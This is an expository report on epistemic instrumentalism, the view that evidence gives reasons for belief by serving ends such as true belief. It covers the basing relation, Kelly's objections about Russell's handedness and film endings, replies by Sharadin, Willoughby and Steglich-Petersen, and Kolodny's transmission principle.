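# Epistemic instrumentalism and believing for epistemic reasons

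## Evidence, ends and believing for a reason

Epistemic instrumentalism is a view about why evidence counts in favour of belief. Instrumentalists think we have reason to believe what the evidence supports in the way that we have reason to take the steps that would achieve a goal. The goal in this case is something like having a true belief on the question at hand. W. V. Quine, Richard Foley, Larry Laudan and Hilary Kornblith have defended versions of the view, and Thomas Kelly's 2003 criticism has shaped much of the argument since.

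Most of that argument concerns which reasons people have. In *Basing Beliefs on Epistemic Reasons* (2025), the philosopher Matthew McGrath looks instead at how people come to believe things for the reasons they have. He works from two ordinary cases. Someone sees the pouring rain and concludes that the planned picnic is off. A real estate agent checks a client's financial statements and concludes that the client cannot afford a certain house. Both people have good reasons for their conclusions and believe them for those reasons. McGrath suggests that believing for those reasons may be part of how they come to have a justified belief, or knowledge.

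### Having a reason and believing for it

Suppose the person at the window in the picnic case sees the rain but pays it no attention, and believes the picnic is off because she read a horoscope predicting a ruined Saturday. She has the same reason as before, but she doesn't believe for that reason. Now suppose the rain does cause her belief, but only by putting her in a bad mood, which makes her expect all her plans to fall through. The rain is still not her reason for believing the picnic is off.

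Philosophers use the term "basing" for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which the person holds it. One belief can cause another without being its basis. In a stock example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man suddenly sees Sylvia, drops his tea in agitation and scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. His belief that he saw Sylvia is among the causes of this belief, but it isn't his evidence for it.

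A belief can also come from something that is not one of the person's own reasons. In the survey article *Epistemic Reasons II*, Jessie has a brain lesion that makes groundless beliefs pop into her head. The lesion is a reason why she has them, in the sense that it explains them, but she has no reasons of her own. Bobby, by contrast, expects a reunion with an old friend because of a message in a fortune cookie. He believes for a reason, but a terrible one, so saying what a person bases a belief on does not imply that the belief is well supported. Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, also distinguish what explains an action from the person's reasons for it. Caffeine is mildly addictive, which may explain why Jane brews coffee every morning, but her own reasons are that it wakes her up and that she likes it.

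Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* gives the clearest case of why it matters whether people believe for the good reasons they have. Two jurors have followed a trial closely, and both have good reason to believe that the defendant, Mansour, is guilty, which he is. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence at the trial, and Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. Both have a true belief and enough evidence for it, but only Miss Knowit knows that he is guilty. The problem with Miss Not's belief is that his looks would have left her just as convinced if the evidence had cleared him.

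Epistemologists say that both jurors have propositional justification, meaning that they have what it takes to justify the belief, whatever they actually base it on. Only Miss Knowit has doxastic justification, meaning that her belief is itself justified because she holds it in the right way. Bondy and Carter think it plausible that knowledge requires doxastic justification, which is why basing matters beyond the study of reasons. A theory that identified people's reasons but left unexplained how anyone could believe for those reasons could not account for jurors like Miss Knowit.

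This point needs three qualifications. First, basing a belief on good reasons does not guarantee that the belief is justified. Turri also describes a juror who concludes that Mansour is guilty from the motive, the threats, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints, but who thinks these facts point to guilt only because she read it in the tea leaves. She has good reasons but misuses them. Second, people can base a belief on reasons they cannot state. A witness too nervous to explain herself can still believe for excellent reasons. Third, some beliefs may need no reason, and Turri's candidate is the belief that one exists. Beliefs like the one about the picnic do need reasons, since nobody is in a position to know that a picnic is off without something to go on.

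### Epistemic, practical and means-end reasons

So far this report has used "reason" to mean evidence, or something a person takes to be evidence. The word has other uses, and instrumentalism is a claim about how its uses relate.

An epistemic reason is a consideration that counts in favour of believing something by bearing on whether it is true. Evidence is the standard example. In *Epistemic Normativity is Independent of Our Goals*, Worsnip uses a conversation from July 2022 to show that the idea is part of everyday thought. You say that the pandemic will be completely over by the following summer, and I ask what reason there is to believe that. If you reply that the belief comforts you, you have misunderstood me. I was asking for something that makes your prediction likely to be true, such as falling case numbers.

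A practical reason for belief is a benefit of holding a belief, offered as a reason to hold it whether or not it is true. The comfort a belief brings is one example, and a reward for believing is another. Philosophers disagree about whether such benefits are reasons to believe or only reasons to wish that one believed.

A means-end reason is a reason to do something because doing it serves an end that one has, or has reason to have. It need not have anything to do with belief. If I want to catch the early train, I have a reason to set an alarm. If I give up the trip and have no other reason to get up early, I no longer have a reason to set the alarm.

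Comfort looks very much like a means-end reason, since the cheerful belief about the pandemic serves the end of feeling calmer. The instrumentalist claims that evidence also gives us means-end reasons, and that these differ from comfort in the end they serve. A false belief can comfort me as well as a true one, but only a true belief serves the end of being right about the pandemic, and evidence indicates which belief is likely to be true.

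Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, who defend instrumentalism in *Instrumental reasons for belief*, hold that evidence for a proposition p favours believing p only where there is reason to seek a true belief about whether p. This is a stronger claim than that following the evidence is useful. In their example, you might buy your niece a toy rubber duck. You have good reason to want the truth about whether it contains harmful chemicals, because she will play with it. That gives you a reason to look for more evidence. It also gives you a reason to believe that the duck contains them, if your evidence makes this likely, because believing it would probably give you the true belief you were after.

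According to the instrumentalist, evidence for p is a reason to believe p only given an end that believing p would serve. This account of the picnic case has two parts, where common sense seems to see only one. The rain makes it likely that the picnic is off, and the person at the window has, or has reason to have, the end of being right about whether it is on, perhaps because she was going to bring the sandwiches. Together these give her a reason to believe that it is off. Without that end, the rain would still be evidence, since how likely it makes a cancellation doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but on the instrumentalist's view it would no longer be a reason for her to believe anything.

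Some instrumentalists ground epistemic reasons in the aims and desires a person actually has, others in the aims she ought to have or has reason to have. McGrath words his account of instrumentalism to cover both versions. On the first version, a realtor who is bored with her job and does not care what her client can afford has no reason to draw the conclusion unless doing so serves some other aim of hers. On the second, she may still have a reason, because her job gives her reason to care.

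The opposing view, anti-instrumentalism, says that what we have reason to believe does not depend on our goals. On this view, the rain is a reason to believe the picnic is off, whatever the person's ends. As Worsnip stresses, the two sides can agree that there are epistemic reasons and agree about most examples of them. They differ over what makes something an epistemic reason.

### Epistemology as engineering

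Much of the original motive for adding an end to this simple picture came from naturalism, the view that the world contains nothing beyond what the sciences can in principle study. In a 1969 essay, Quine proposed that epistemology should become part of psychology and study how people form beliefs about the world from sensory stimulation. Jaegwon Kim objected that we can learn from psychology how we acquire our beliefs but not which of them are justified, and that an epistemology without justification is no longer epistemology.

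Quine had already answered the general worry in a 1986 reply to Morton White, where he wrote that "normative epistemology is a branch of engineering". He described it as the technology of finding the truth or, more cautiously, of prediction. It uses mathematics to expose the gambler's fallacy, psychology to guard against perceptual illusion and wishful thinking, and physics and neurology to discount reports of the occult. *Epistemology as Engineering?* (2006) develops the comparison using bridge design. Engineers say that one design is better than another, or that a bridge in a certain place ought to withstand certain winds, and no one finds these judgements mysterious. They are relative to a purpose, so a good bridge for pedestrians may be a bad one for cars. Once we state the purpose, we can settle the rest with physics, geology and economics. If "you ought to believe this" works in the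 same way, it requires nothing that science cannot supply, because it depends only on an end and on facts about what would achieve it.

This idea is attractive but explains less than it may seem to. An engineer can tell you how to build a bridge, but usually not whether a bridge is worth having for its own sake. McGrath, in *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity*, describes Kornblith's complaint that one could just as easily define a technology of false belief, with its own efficient methods, and that Quine's remark does not explain what is so special about truth. *Epistemology as Engineering?* concludes that the reply answers only the four least sophisticated of seven versions of the objection that a scientific epistemology cannot tell us how we ought to believe.

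Instrumentalists who appeal to the ends people ought to have can say more about why truth matters. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper accept, however, that such an account is hard to fit into a naturalist picture, because it starts from a claim about what people should aim at. They are attracted instead by its treatment of reasons for belief and reasons for action as a single kind, which we understand fairly well.

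Quine's examples, avoiding the gambler's fallacy and discounting occult testimony, are also policies that apply to many beliefs. There is little doubt that we do better with good policies than with bad ones. It is a further claim that some end makes this afternoon's rain a reason to believe that the picnic is off.

### What the norms say and why we should follow them

Côté-Bouchard argues in *Two Types of Epistemic Instrumentalism* that the term "epistemic instrumentalism" covers two claims, and that philosophers have often moved between them without noticing. Both claims concern epistemic norms, the standards that determine when a belief is reasonable, permissible or justified.

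Norm-instrumentalism is a claim about the content of epistemic norms. It holds that they require us to take the means to our epistemic ends, such as believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, so that being epistemically rational just is taking those means. Source-instrumentalism is a claim about why we should follow the norms, whatever their content. It holds that we have reason to follow them because, and so far as, doing so serves our ends, which can be of any sort, including money or a good night's sleep.

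Côté-Bouchard explains the difference between norm-instrumentalism and source-instrumentalism by comparing them with theories that base morality on God's commands. One person might think that moral rules are God's commands, and that we should obey them because obedience makes human lives go well. Another might think that morality tells us to maximise happiness, and that we should do so because God commands it. God determines what the rules are in the first theory and why we should follow them in the second, and neither theory entails the other. Similarly, someone who accepts only source-instrumentalism could hold that epistemic norms tell us to follow the evidence, whatever our ends, and that a researcher has reason to obey them because she wants recognition as a top scientist. Côté-Bouchard reads David Papineau as accepting only norm-instrumentalism. On this reading, the norms tell us to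 take the means to true belief, and their authority comes from several things, including moral value. This position is rare, and most who accept norm-instrumentalism either accept source-instrumentalism too or leave aside the question of authority.

If norm-instrumentalism is right, the rain can support the belief that the picnic is off only if the person has the relevant end. A source-instrumentalist can say instead that the rain bears on whether to believe this because of a rule about evidence, and that the person's ends explain why she should care about following that rule.

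Kornblith's own theory is of this second sort. On his view, anyone with desires has a practical reason to want true beliefs, since we use our beliefs to work out how to get what we desire. McGrath grants that this goes some way towards showing why we should care about having our beliefs fit the evidence, but thinks it does much less to show how a particular piece of evidence gives someone a reason to hold or drop a particular belief. In his example, a man believes that his cat is outdoors until his wife mentions that it is napping among the books, and he looks round and sees that she is right. What now counts against his belief seems to be her remark and the sight of the cat, not the general benefits of believing truths. Instrumentalism about epistemic reasons, as discussed here, has to address particular cases like this as well as the general policy of fitting beliefs to the evidence.

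Suppose a person looks out of the window and concludes that the picnic is off. If asked why she thinks so, she will say that it is pouring. She won't mention wanting a true belief about the picnic, and it would be odd if she did. Yet if the instrumentalist is right, the rain is a reason for her to believe this only because of some such end, and the rain is also the reason for which she believes it. McGrath argues that instrumentalists do a poor job of fitting these two claims together. The question is whether a means-end account can explain how she gets from the rain to the belief and, if it can, where the end comes in.

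## Which end evidence is supposed to serve, and people who lack it

The person at the window was going to bring the sandwiches, so a true belief about the picnic is obviously useful to her. That is partly why a means-end account of her reason sounds natural. But people also believe things on good evidence when the beliefs have no such use, and an instrumentalist has to say which end the evidence serves then. The three main candidates are believing the truth in general, believing the truth on the particular question, and whatever else the person happens to want. Worsnip argues that each of them gives the wrong result in some cases.

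### Truth in general, or truth on one question

Richard Foley described our epistemic goal as now believing what is true and now not believing what is false, whatever the subject. If everyone had this goal, evidence about anything would serve it, and the instrumentalist account would cover every case. Foley thought it might even be impossible to lack the goal, at least if we understand goals broadly enough, since most of us are curious about the world.

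Worsnip denies having the goal of believing the truth on every subject. Someone with that goal would have a reason to find out how many unicycles there are in Mexico City. Worsnip has no reason of any significant strength to spend his time on that, and presumably neither do you.

Some philosophers appeal to value instead of goals. They hold that true belief is good in itself, so evidence gives us a reason to believe because believing is likely to bring about something good. McGrath thinks this is hopeless. Suppose there was a two-inch dust bunny on his floor last Tuesday. He can't see how his believing the truth about its length makes the world any better. Any value it had would be tiny and could support only a tiny reason, whereas we often have strong reasons to believe things even about matters like this. Also, if what counts is the total of true beliefs, a person could have an epistemic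 reason to believe something against the evidence because the mistake would lead her to more truths later. Foley's "now" rules out such trades over time, but it doesn't explain why people who don't care about dust have reasons to believe things about it.

The end of having a true belief on one particular question fits real people much better. If you want to know when the café opens, the sign on the door serves that end. But Worsnip has no such end concerning unicycles, and he points out that he would still have a strong reason to believe that Mexico City has 5,327 of them if someone confronted him with strong evidence. He would have had no reason to look for that evidence, though the general goal would give him one, along with a reason to believe what the evidence shows. The particular goal gives him no reason to look for the evidence or to believe it.

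Stephen Grimm put a similar dilemma in terms of value. Either true beliefs are valuable only on matters that interest us, in which case it should be out of place to criticise a careless belief about something trivial, or all true beliefs are valuable, which he finds deeply implausible. His example is a person who idly and sloppily counts the motes of dust on his desk and concludes that there are eighteen. We still think this belief is unjustified. *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), a handout from a Harvard seminar, sensibly points out that someone who bothers to count has arguably become interested in the answer. Beliefs that people form automatically, without having asked the question, are therefore better test cases. The same caution applies to many of the examples in this debate.

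### Whatever one happens to want

Kornblith's *Epistemic Normativity* (1993) tries to do without a special goal of truth. It criticizes Stephen Stich's suggestion that we should prefer whichever ways of forming beliefs best get us what we value for its own sake. Kornblith replied that this changes the subject. Falsely believing that I am the most popular person in the neighbourhood might get me a good deal of what I value, but that wouldn't make the belief justified. He still kept desire as his starting point.

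1. Anyone who has desires and uses beliefs to pursue them has to weigh the costs and benefits of the things they might do.
2. This weighing serves their desires only if the beliefs that go into it are, by and large, true. To choose between two toasters, I need to be right about what would follow from buying each, about how much I value those results, and about the arithmetic.
3. Those beliefs depend on a great many others, so I have reason to want the others to be true as well.
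4. So anyone with desires has a practical reason to want true beliefs, whatever the desires are and whether or not they care about truth for its own sake.
5. Some ways of forming beliefs tend to lead to the truth. Everyone therefore has a practical reason to want to form beliefs in those ways, and so to want beliefs that meet truth-centred norms.

McGrath, who spells out the third step for Kornblith, sees why this is attractive. It doesn't require anyone to have a special desire for truth, yet its norms are the same for everyone, whereas Stich's would recommend different beliefs to people who value different things. McGrath also thinks that if, as many ethicists now hold, a desire alone gives nobody a reason to act, the argument could survive by starting from the aims people have reason to have.

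His first reservation is that Kornblith shows we have a reason to want true beliefs, but not that we have more reason to want them than to want a convenient mixture of true beliefs about oncoming cars, steep drops and toasters, and comforting or popular ones about ourselves, politics and religion. Against Stich, Kornblith assumed that a way of forming beliefs suited to getting what we value would produce mostly false ones. Kornblith's own argument suggests the opposite, because such a system would need to get most practical matters right. McGrath compares this with Glaucon's challenge to Socrates in Plato's *Republic*. Glaucon could admit that being moral has some advantages and still insist that he has more reason to be amoral. Kornblith might answer that nobody can maintain two systems, one for cars and one for self-esteem, so following the evidence on every subject is the best policy we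 can manage. That may be true, but it is a question for psychology, and the answer isn't obvious, since plenty of people seem to be careful about money but careless about politics.

McGrath's second reservation, the one about the sleeping cat, would remain even if Kornblith could answer the first. Sometimes a particular reason does depend on a general one. If parking in a certain spot in a deserted town is illegal but would hurt nobody, the law gives me a reason not to park there only because I have a reason to care about obeying the law. Other reasons don't work like this. We have good reason to want to fear dangerous things, but the reason to fear this tiger is that it is dangerous, and that would be a reason to fear it whether or not fearing dangerous things was a good habit in general. McGrath thinks evidence gives us reasons to believe in the same way that the tiger's danger gives us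 a reason to fear it. He concludes that we have practical reasons to be people who follow the evidence and epistemic reasons to believe particular things, and that the epistemic reasons don't come from the practical ones.

Worsnip raises a different objection to basing epistemic reasons only on practical ends. Suppose he gets good evidence that he may soon lose his job. A true belief about this would help him, because he could start looking for another one, but it would also set off his anxiety disorder. If evidence gives him a reason to believe only through his practical goals, then his goal of staying employed gives him a reason for the belief, his goal of managing his anxiety gives him a reason against it, and the two reasons seem to be of exactly the same kind. It is then hard to explain why one of them is epistemic, or to make sense of the ordinary thought that, as far as the evidence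 goes, he ought to believe that his job is at risk regardless of his anxiety. Someone who appeals to the end of having a true belief about the job avoids this difficulty, because believing that it is at risk serves that end and staying calm does not.

### Russell's writing hand and the end of the film

The standard objection to instrumentalism comes from Kelly's *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003), which argues that evidence can give us reasons for belief even on subjects we don't care about. Kelly first observes that when I offer someone evidence, I don't first find out what her goals are, and when I make up my own mind, I don't check mine. An instrumentalist could explain this by saying that everyone shares the relevant goal, so nobody needs to ask. Kelly answers that we don't all share it, and uses himself as the example. He doesn't care whether Bertrand Russell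 was right- or left-handed, or whether the American politician Hubert Humphrey was an only child. He says he doesn't prefer true beliefs on these subjects to no beliefs, or even to false ones. Yet good evidence that Russell was right-handed would be a reason for him to believe it.

Kelly's other kind of case is harder for the instrumentalist, because the person has an end that the belief would frustrate. In his example, he hasn't seen a film and would rather not know how it ends. If someone tells him the ending, he has an excellent reason to believe it, even though the belief serves none of his ends and frustrates his wish not to know.

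Philosophers now call this the too-few-reasons objection. In Kelly's cases, believing would serve no end, but there is still a reason to believe. Instrumentalists must therefore either show that believing does serve some end in these cases or deny that the evidence is a reason to believe.

Some attempts to find an end fail. One is to say that Kelly wants the truth about the film but wants the suspense more. That might be right about the film, but it can't be right about Humphrey's siblings, where, as *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* points out, there is no competing goal. Another is to say that belief by its nature aims at truth, so anyone who has a belief has the aim of believing truly. Kelly replies that hearts have the aim of pumping blood, and it doesn't follow that people with hearts have that aim. Also, the person who has just heard the ending may not have formed the belief yet,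 and the evidence already seems to be a reason to form it.

An instrumentalist might appeal to the ends people ought to have, whatever they actually want. In *Epistemic instrumentalism, permissibility, and reasons for belief*, Steglich-Petersen, himself an instrumentalist, doubts that this helps. A true belief about the number of dust specks on his desk seems to serve no value or duty, and learning the ending of a thriller too soon seems a pity, other things being equal. These cases are as much a problem for an account based on ends we should have as for one based on ends we do have.

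### Looking for an end that everyone has

Sharadin (2016), in *Epistemic instrumentalism and the reason to believe in accord with the evidence*, sets the problem out as three claims that can't all be true:

1. The reason to believe in accord with the evidence is a reason for everyone.
2. It is a means-end reason.
3. No means-end reason is a reason for everyone.

The third claim looks plausible because people want different things. For example, the fact that the New York Mets are in the playoffs gives someone a reason to buy tickets only if seeing them play would serve that person's interests. Anti-instrumentalists reject the second claim. Sharadin, an instrumentalist, accepts it and thinks other instrumentalists have gone wrong by attacking the third.

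Some instrumentalists say that everyone has an interest in truth as such. Sharadin replies that Kelly seems to be a counterexample. It would be circular to insist that Kelly must have this interest because the epistemic reason applies to him, since the interest is supposed to explain why the reason applies. Sharadin compares Kelly to Iago, whose lack of interest in other people's good is a problem for theories that base morality on what we all care about.

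Côté-Bouchard proposes a less obvious end that people might share, that of acting for genuine reasons. He thinks anyone must have this end to be an agent at all. Willoughby (2023), in *Against Universal Epistemic Instrumentalism*, accepts this claim about agents but questions whether people in general have the goal. People constantly talk about wanting to be healthy or rich, and they remark on nearly choking on a chip, which suggests that they want to go on breathing. Almost nobody mentions wanting to act for genuine reasons. Willoughby concludes that most people may not be "agents" in the required sense. The argument is a little hasty, since people rarely mention goals that nothing threatens, but it does put the burden of proof on those who say that people have this goal.

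An instrumentalist can also look for some end that evidence serves in each case, rather than one end that everyone shares. Sharadin reads Kornblith this way. Robert Nozick had suggested that truth is useful for almost any purpose, but Kelly's cases could be among the exceptions, so the instrumentalist has to claim that true belief always helps. Mark Schroeder has sketched how this might be so. Because beliefs are connected, a mistake about something trivial may lead to other mistakes, and eventually to one about a question that matters to the person.

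Sharadin tests this by supposing that he wakes up with the groundless and false belief that it rained in Paris on Napoleon's twenty-second birthday, and keeps it for a few minutes until a colleague proves him wrong. All he wants during those minutes is a cup of coffee. For that he needs true beliefs about filters, money and which shops are open, and he can't see how his error about the rain would make him any less likely to have them. Schroeder needs every proposition to be connected to the person's interests in this way, and there is little reason to think they all are.

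Schroeder also relies on chance. In a case Côté-Bouchard models on Kelly's film example, Max has missed the finale of his favourite series and hears from a colleague that a certain character dies. Knowing this might be useful later, perhaps in a conversation or a radio quiz. If any chance of promoting a goal, however small, is enough for a reason, then Max has a reason to believe his colleague. Willoughby objects that reasons of this kind are everywhere. There is also some chance that ignoring the evidence will turn out well for Max, so he has the same kind of reason to ignore it, yet nobody thinks of it as a reason. The defender must now explain why we notice the first reason and not the second. The explanation can't be that one rests only on some chance of promoting a goal, since both do. Willoughby argues that whatever explains the difference will also explain our judgement about Max,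 so we don't need reasons of this kind to explain it.

The last attempt of this sort appeals to policies rather than single beliefs. Perhaps following the evidence as a general rule serves Max's goals, and this gives him a reason to follow it even when he would rather not. Worsnip objects that if all that matters is advancing my goals, the usual benefits of a rule give me no reason to follow it when I can see that doing so won't advance them. Willoughby turns the same complaint into a dilemma. If keeping to the rule on this occasion helps Max, perhaps by preserving a good habit, then he has an ordinary means-end reason and we don't need to mention rules. If it doesn't help him, then his reason to keep to it isn't a means-end reason. Appealing to the value of habits covers more cases. But if Max knows he is about to die and only wants to see the finale first, he has no use for good habits,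 and his colleague's remark still looks like a reason to believe that the character is dead.

### Denying that the evidence is a reason

In a 2007 reply to Kelly, Adam Leite considered a different response, that someone with no relevant goal who comes across evidence about Russell's handedness may simply have no reason to believe what it indicates. Leite isn't an instrumentalist, but he suggested that an instrumentalist could explain why we feel otherwise by saying that it serves our goals overall to accept norms on which believing on good evidence is praiseworthy, even when the believer has no good means-end reason for the particular belief.

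Kelly's answer the same year raised the question of what evidence could be on Leite's view. Most people assume that evidence for a claim is a reason to believe it, so anyone who follows Leite's suggestion needs an account of evidence on which it can fail to be a reason. Instrumentalists can accept this, since they already say that the rain would be evidence of a cancellation even for someone with no reason to believe in one. It is harder for them to explain what is wrong with a person who has the evidence in front of her and disregards it. In Kelly's view she is irrational, whether or not she cares about Russell.

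Steglich-Petersen tries to explain this in terms of permission. Our evidence supports endlessly many claims that we have never thought about. If you have evidence that the cakes are burning, you also have evidence that either the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, but you are not at fault for having no belief about that. So he argues that the strongest rule that holds for all evidence and all beliefs is that you may believe something if and only if you have adequate evidence for it. Permission to believe something isn't a reason to believe it. Evidence gives us a positive reason only when we have reason to seek the truth, as in the rubber duck case. On this view, Kelly may believe that Russell was right-handed if and only if he has adequate evidence, but he never has a positive reason to believe it, so instrumentalists don't have to explain why he has one.

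They do have to explain the permission. Steglich-Petersen derives it from a rule about consistency. If you aim at a true belief on some question, and you know that relying on evidence is the only workable way to get one, you must rely on the evidence or give up the aim. Someone who believes without evidence and has no aim of believing truly doesn't break this rule, so he appeals to evolution to explain what has gone wrong. On his account, natural selection favoured the mechanisms that regulate our beliefs because they tend to produce true ones, and a groundless belief about a trivial matter is a failure of those mechanisms. He adds that we are all guilty of this minor failure and that nobody would normally blame us for it.

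Worsnip has two objections. The first is that a consideration can be a reason by making something permissible. Suppose I could reasonably become either an artist or a doctor. Neither is required, but there are good reasons for each, and without them it might not be permissible to choose it. By contrast, tapping my head ten seconds from now is permissible merely because nothing forbids it. Belief is like the choice of career because it needs evidence to be permissible at all, so the evidence acts as a reason.

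The second objection is that Steglich-Petersen's examples concern claims the person has never considered. Once I consider a question, I can't avoid taking some attitude to it, because failing to make up my mind counts as suspending judgement. If I then have decisive evidence, believing seems to be the only permissible option. The evidence about the unicycles makes Worsnip consider the question, and he is then required to believe that there are 5,327 of them, although believing this advances no goal of his. Kelly makes a similar point in his reply to Leite. Even Gilbert Harman, who first argued that we needn't clutter our minds with trivial beliefs, thought it absurd to give this as a reason for not believing something one is already considering.

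Steglich-Petersen has a partial defence. He thinks it arbitrary to say that we face demands only about truths we are considering, since we could then escape the demands by turning our attention elsewhere. But Worsnip doesn't need to say which truths ought to concern us. He needs only one person who is still considering the question, and Kelly is such a person as soon as he hears how the film ends. To maintain his position, Steglich-Petersen would have to say that Kelly could understand the evidence perfectly, keep the question in mind, suspend judgement and do nothing wrong. Few people will accept that, so Worsnip has the stronger argument on this point.

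Another option is to weaken the word "reason". On this view, saying that Kelly has an epistemic reason to believe that Russell was right-handed means only that he would have a real reason to believe it if he had the goal of believing the truth on the matter. He need not have that goal. Worsnip calls this perhaps the best version of instrumentalism, but he thinks it makes epistemic reasons too easy to come by. We could just as well define "counter-epistemic" reasons as those a person would have if her goal were to believe falsehoods, and by that standard Kelly has as good a reason to believe that Russell was left-handed. The instrumentalist would have to explain why epistemic reasons matter more than counter-epistemic ones for someone who has neither goal. Steglich-Petersen once held a view of this type and now accepts that it is unclear how such reasons could have the right force.

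### Other people's ends

If Kelly has no end that a true belief about Russell would serve, perhaps other people do. Michelle Dyke has proposed that epistemic reasons come from the aims of our communities, so an individual can have these reasons without sharing those aims. This is ingenious, because examples like Kelly's only show that individuals lack certain goals. It also means that Worsnip's anxious employee can't weigh his peace of mind against the evidence as a reason of the same kind, since managing his anxiety is his own goal and not his community's. Grimm similarly suggests that we should judge a person's beliefs by how they help everyone's practical goals, because we ought to preserve whatever other people might need.

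*Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* replies to Grimm that this principle would oblige me not to crumple a piece of scrap paper, in case somebody turned out to want a smooth one. The main difficulty for Dyke is one Willoughby raises in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism* (2022), which is how a community's goal gives a reason to a member who neither shares nor endorses it. Belonging to a community that pursues sexist ends doesn't give me a reason to pursue them. If Dyke replied that epistemic ends are better than sexist ones, the worth of the ends would be what gave me the reason. She would then need to explain what is worthwhile about a true belief concerning Russell's handedness, which was the original problem.

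### Widespread but not universal

Sharadin and Willoughby both think instrumentalists should claim only that nearly everyone nearly always has a reason to follow the evidence, and explain why we mistake this for a universal truth. Sharadin's explanation is that we hardly ever meet an exception, because we are interested in a wide range of questions and true beliefs about many others help us indirectly. He thinks that when we seem to have found an exception, we have probably overlooked one of the person's interests. He also borrows Sinan Dogramaci's idea that we call beliefs rational or irrational partly to coordinate, so that people can rely on one another as sources. Admitting exceptions for people with unusual interests would undermine this coordination.

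Willoughby adds an account of the end itself, by analogy with health. Some people want to be healthy for its own sake. Others don't think about health, but they want a career, a loving relationship or a better golf swing, and being healthy helps with all of these. Willoughby calls health an "embedded" goal, one that a person has because achieving it promotes so many of her other goals, whether or not she has ever thought of it. An embedded goal is steadier than a wish to go for a walk, which comes and goes. He argues that following epistemic norms is also an embedded goal, because it helps us find food, keep promises to our future selves, and be people whom others trust and don't find strange. Since a person can have this goal without thinking of it, the account also covers young children and animals. They can believe things reasonably or unreasonably, even though they have no concept of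 truth and so can't want it.

Willoughby replies to Kelly's cases that in ordinary life Max does have goals that believing his colleague would serve. If Max refused to believe that the character was dead, the colleague might feel distrusted or think less of him. If we change the case so that Max cares only about believing that the character survived, Willoughby thinks he has no epistemic reason either to believe his colleague or not to, and is neither epistemically rational nor irrational, whatever he believes. Willoughby supposes that most philosophers judge otherwise because treating evidence as a reason for everyone is an excellent rule of thumb, which they are applying to someone unlike the people it was made for. He would like to see experiments on how uniform the judgement is. He also thinks his opponents have to accept a suspicious coincidence, since they agree that following the evidence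 is extremely useful and then add that we have a separate reason to do it.

The coincidence is less suspicious than Willoughby suggests, because an anti-instrumentalist can say that evidence both is useful to us and gives us reasons to believe because it indicates what is true. The first stage of his reply is also weaker than it looks. Sparing a colleague's feelings is a benefit of believing them whether or not the belief is true, like the comfort of believing that the pandemic is nearly over. It would give Max the same reason to believe a colleague who was plainly guessing. Max could also spare his colleague's feelings by just nodding. Willoughby does say that most people can't keep up a pretence. That is plausible if they have to deny that there are cars on the road, but not if the pretence is about a television series.

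The second stage is more persuasive. It is hard to be confident about what a being with a single goal has reason to believe, and we shouldn't accept or reject a theory because of our verdict on him. But Kelly's own examples are about Kelly, who has many goals and, like most people, doesn't care about Russell's handedness. To cover Kelly, Willoughby has to rely on the general usefulness of following epistemic norms, which again raises the rejoinder to policies and the question McGrath put to Kornblith. Willoughby deliberately leaves open what the norms are, so his theory could be merely source-instrumentalism. An instrumentalist who wants the end to help make the rain a reason to believe that the picnic is off needs an end more specific to the case. The best candidate is still the one Steglich-Petersen and Skipper propose, which is having a true belief about whether the picnic is on. But this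 implies that someone who has no reason to want the truth about the picnic has no reason to believe that it is off.

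## How a reason passes from the end to a particular belief

Even if the person at the window has reason to want the truth about the picnic, the instrumentalist still has to explain how this gives her a reason for the particular belief that the picnic is off. The usual explanation is that a reason to achieve an end passes to the means that would achieve it. Philosophers call this "transmission".

Most of them accept that transmission happens, but they disagree about the rule it follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes problems for several simple rules. One is that if you ought to achieve an end, you ought to take any means that would be enough to achieve it. Suppose you ought to take a job in Alaska, and flying there would cost more than you would earn, while a merchant ship would take you for free. Flying would be enough to get you there,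 but you ought not to fly.

The strength of a reason to take a means seems to depend partly on how likely the means is to work, even when the end can't be achieved without it. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's example, Professor Procrastinate has good reason to review a book and can't review it without accepting the commission, but if he accepts he almost certainly won't write the review. His reason to accept seems weaker than that of a reliable colleague in the same position. This is a problem for the view that the reason for an end passes at full strength to any necessary means.

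### Kolodny's principle

Steglich-Petersen and Skipper use Niko Kolodny's General Transmission Principle. According to this principle, if you have a reason to pursue an end, and there is some chance that doing a certain thing would help bring it about, you have a reason to do that thing. The strength of that reason depends on how strong your reason to pursue the end is and how likely the thing is to help.

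Kolodny adds that the help must not be superfluous. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a doctor who is certain to give a patient a drug that will relieve his pain. A second drug would cancel the effect of the first and then combine with it to relieve the pain. The second drug would help cause the relief, but the doctor seems to have no reason to give it.

Something can help bring about an end by being part of it as well as by causing it. Playing one bar of a sonata, for example, helps bring about a performance of the sonata. Steglich-Petersen, in *An Instrumentalist Explanation of Pragmatic Encroachment*, uses this to apply the principle to belief. If your end is to have a true belief about whether the picnic is off, and it is off, then believing that it is off is itself achieving your end, rather than a cause of achieving it. The probabilities in the principle are relative to the person's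 own evidence, so someone can have a good reason to take a means that, unknown to her, will fail.

Now take Ana, who has promised to cook for the picnic. An epistemic reason follows in a few steps.

1. Ana has reason to pursue the end of having a true belief about whether the picnic is off.
2. If it is off, she would achieve this end by believing that it is off.
3. Her evidence makes it likely that the picnic is off.
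4. So her evidence makes it likely that she would achieve the end by believing that it is off.
5. By Kolodny's principle, she therefore has a reason to believe that it is off. Its strength depends on how much reason she has to want the truth and on how likely her evidence makes it that the picnic is off.

The same argument would work for an action. A timetable bears on whether to run for a train because it shows how likely you are to catch it, and on this account the rain bears on what Ana should believe because it shows how likely the belief is to be true. Steglich-Petersen acknowledges that he assumes we already know what evidence is and how probable it makes things. He aims to explain why evidence gives people reasons, not what makes something evidence.

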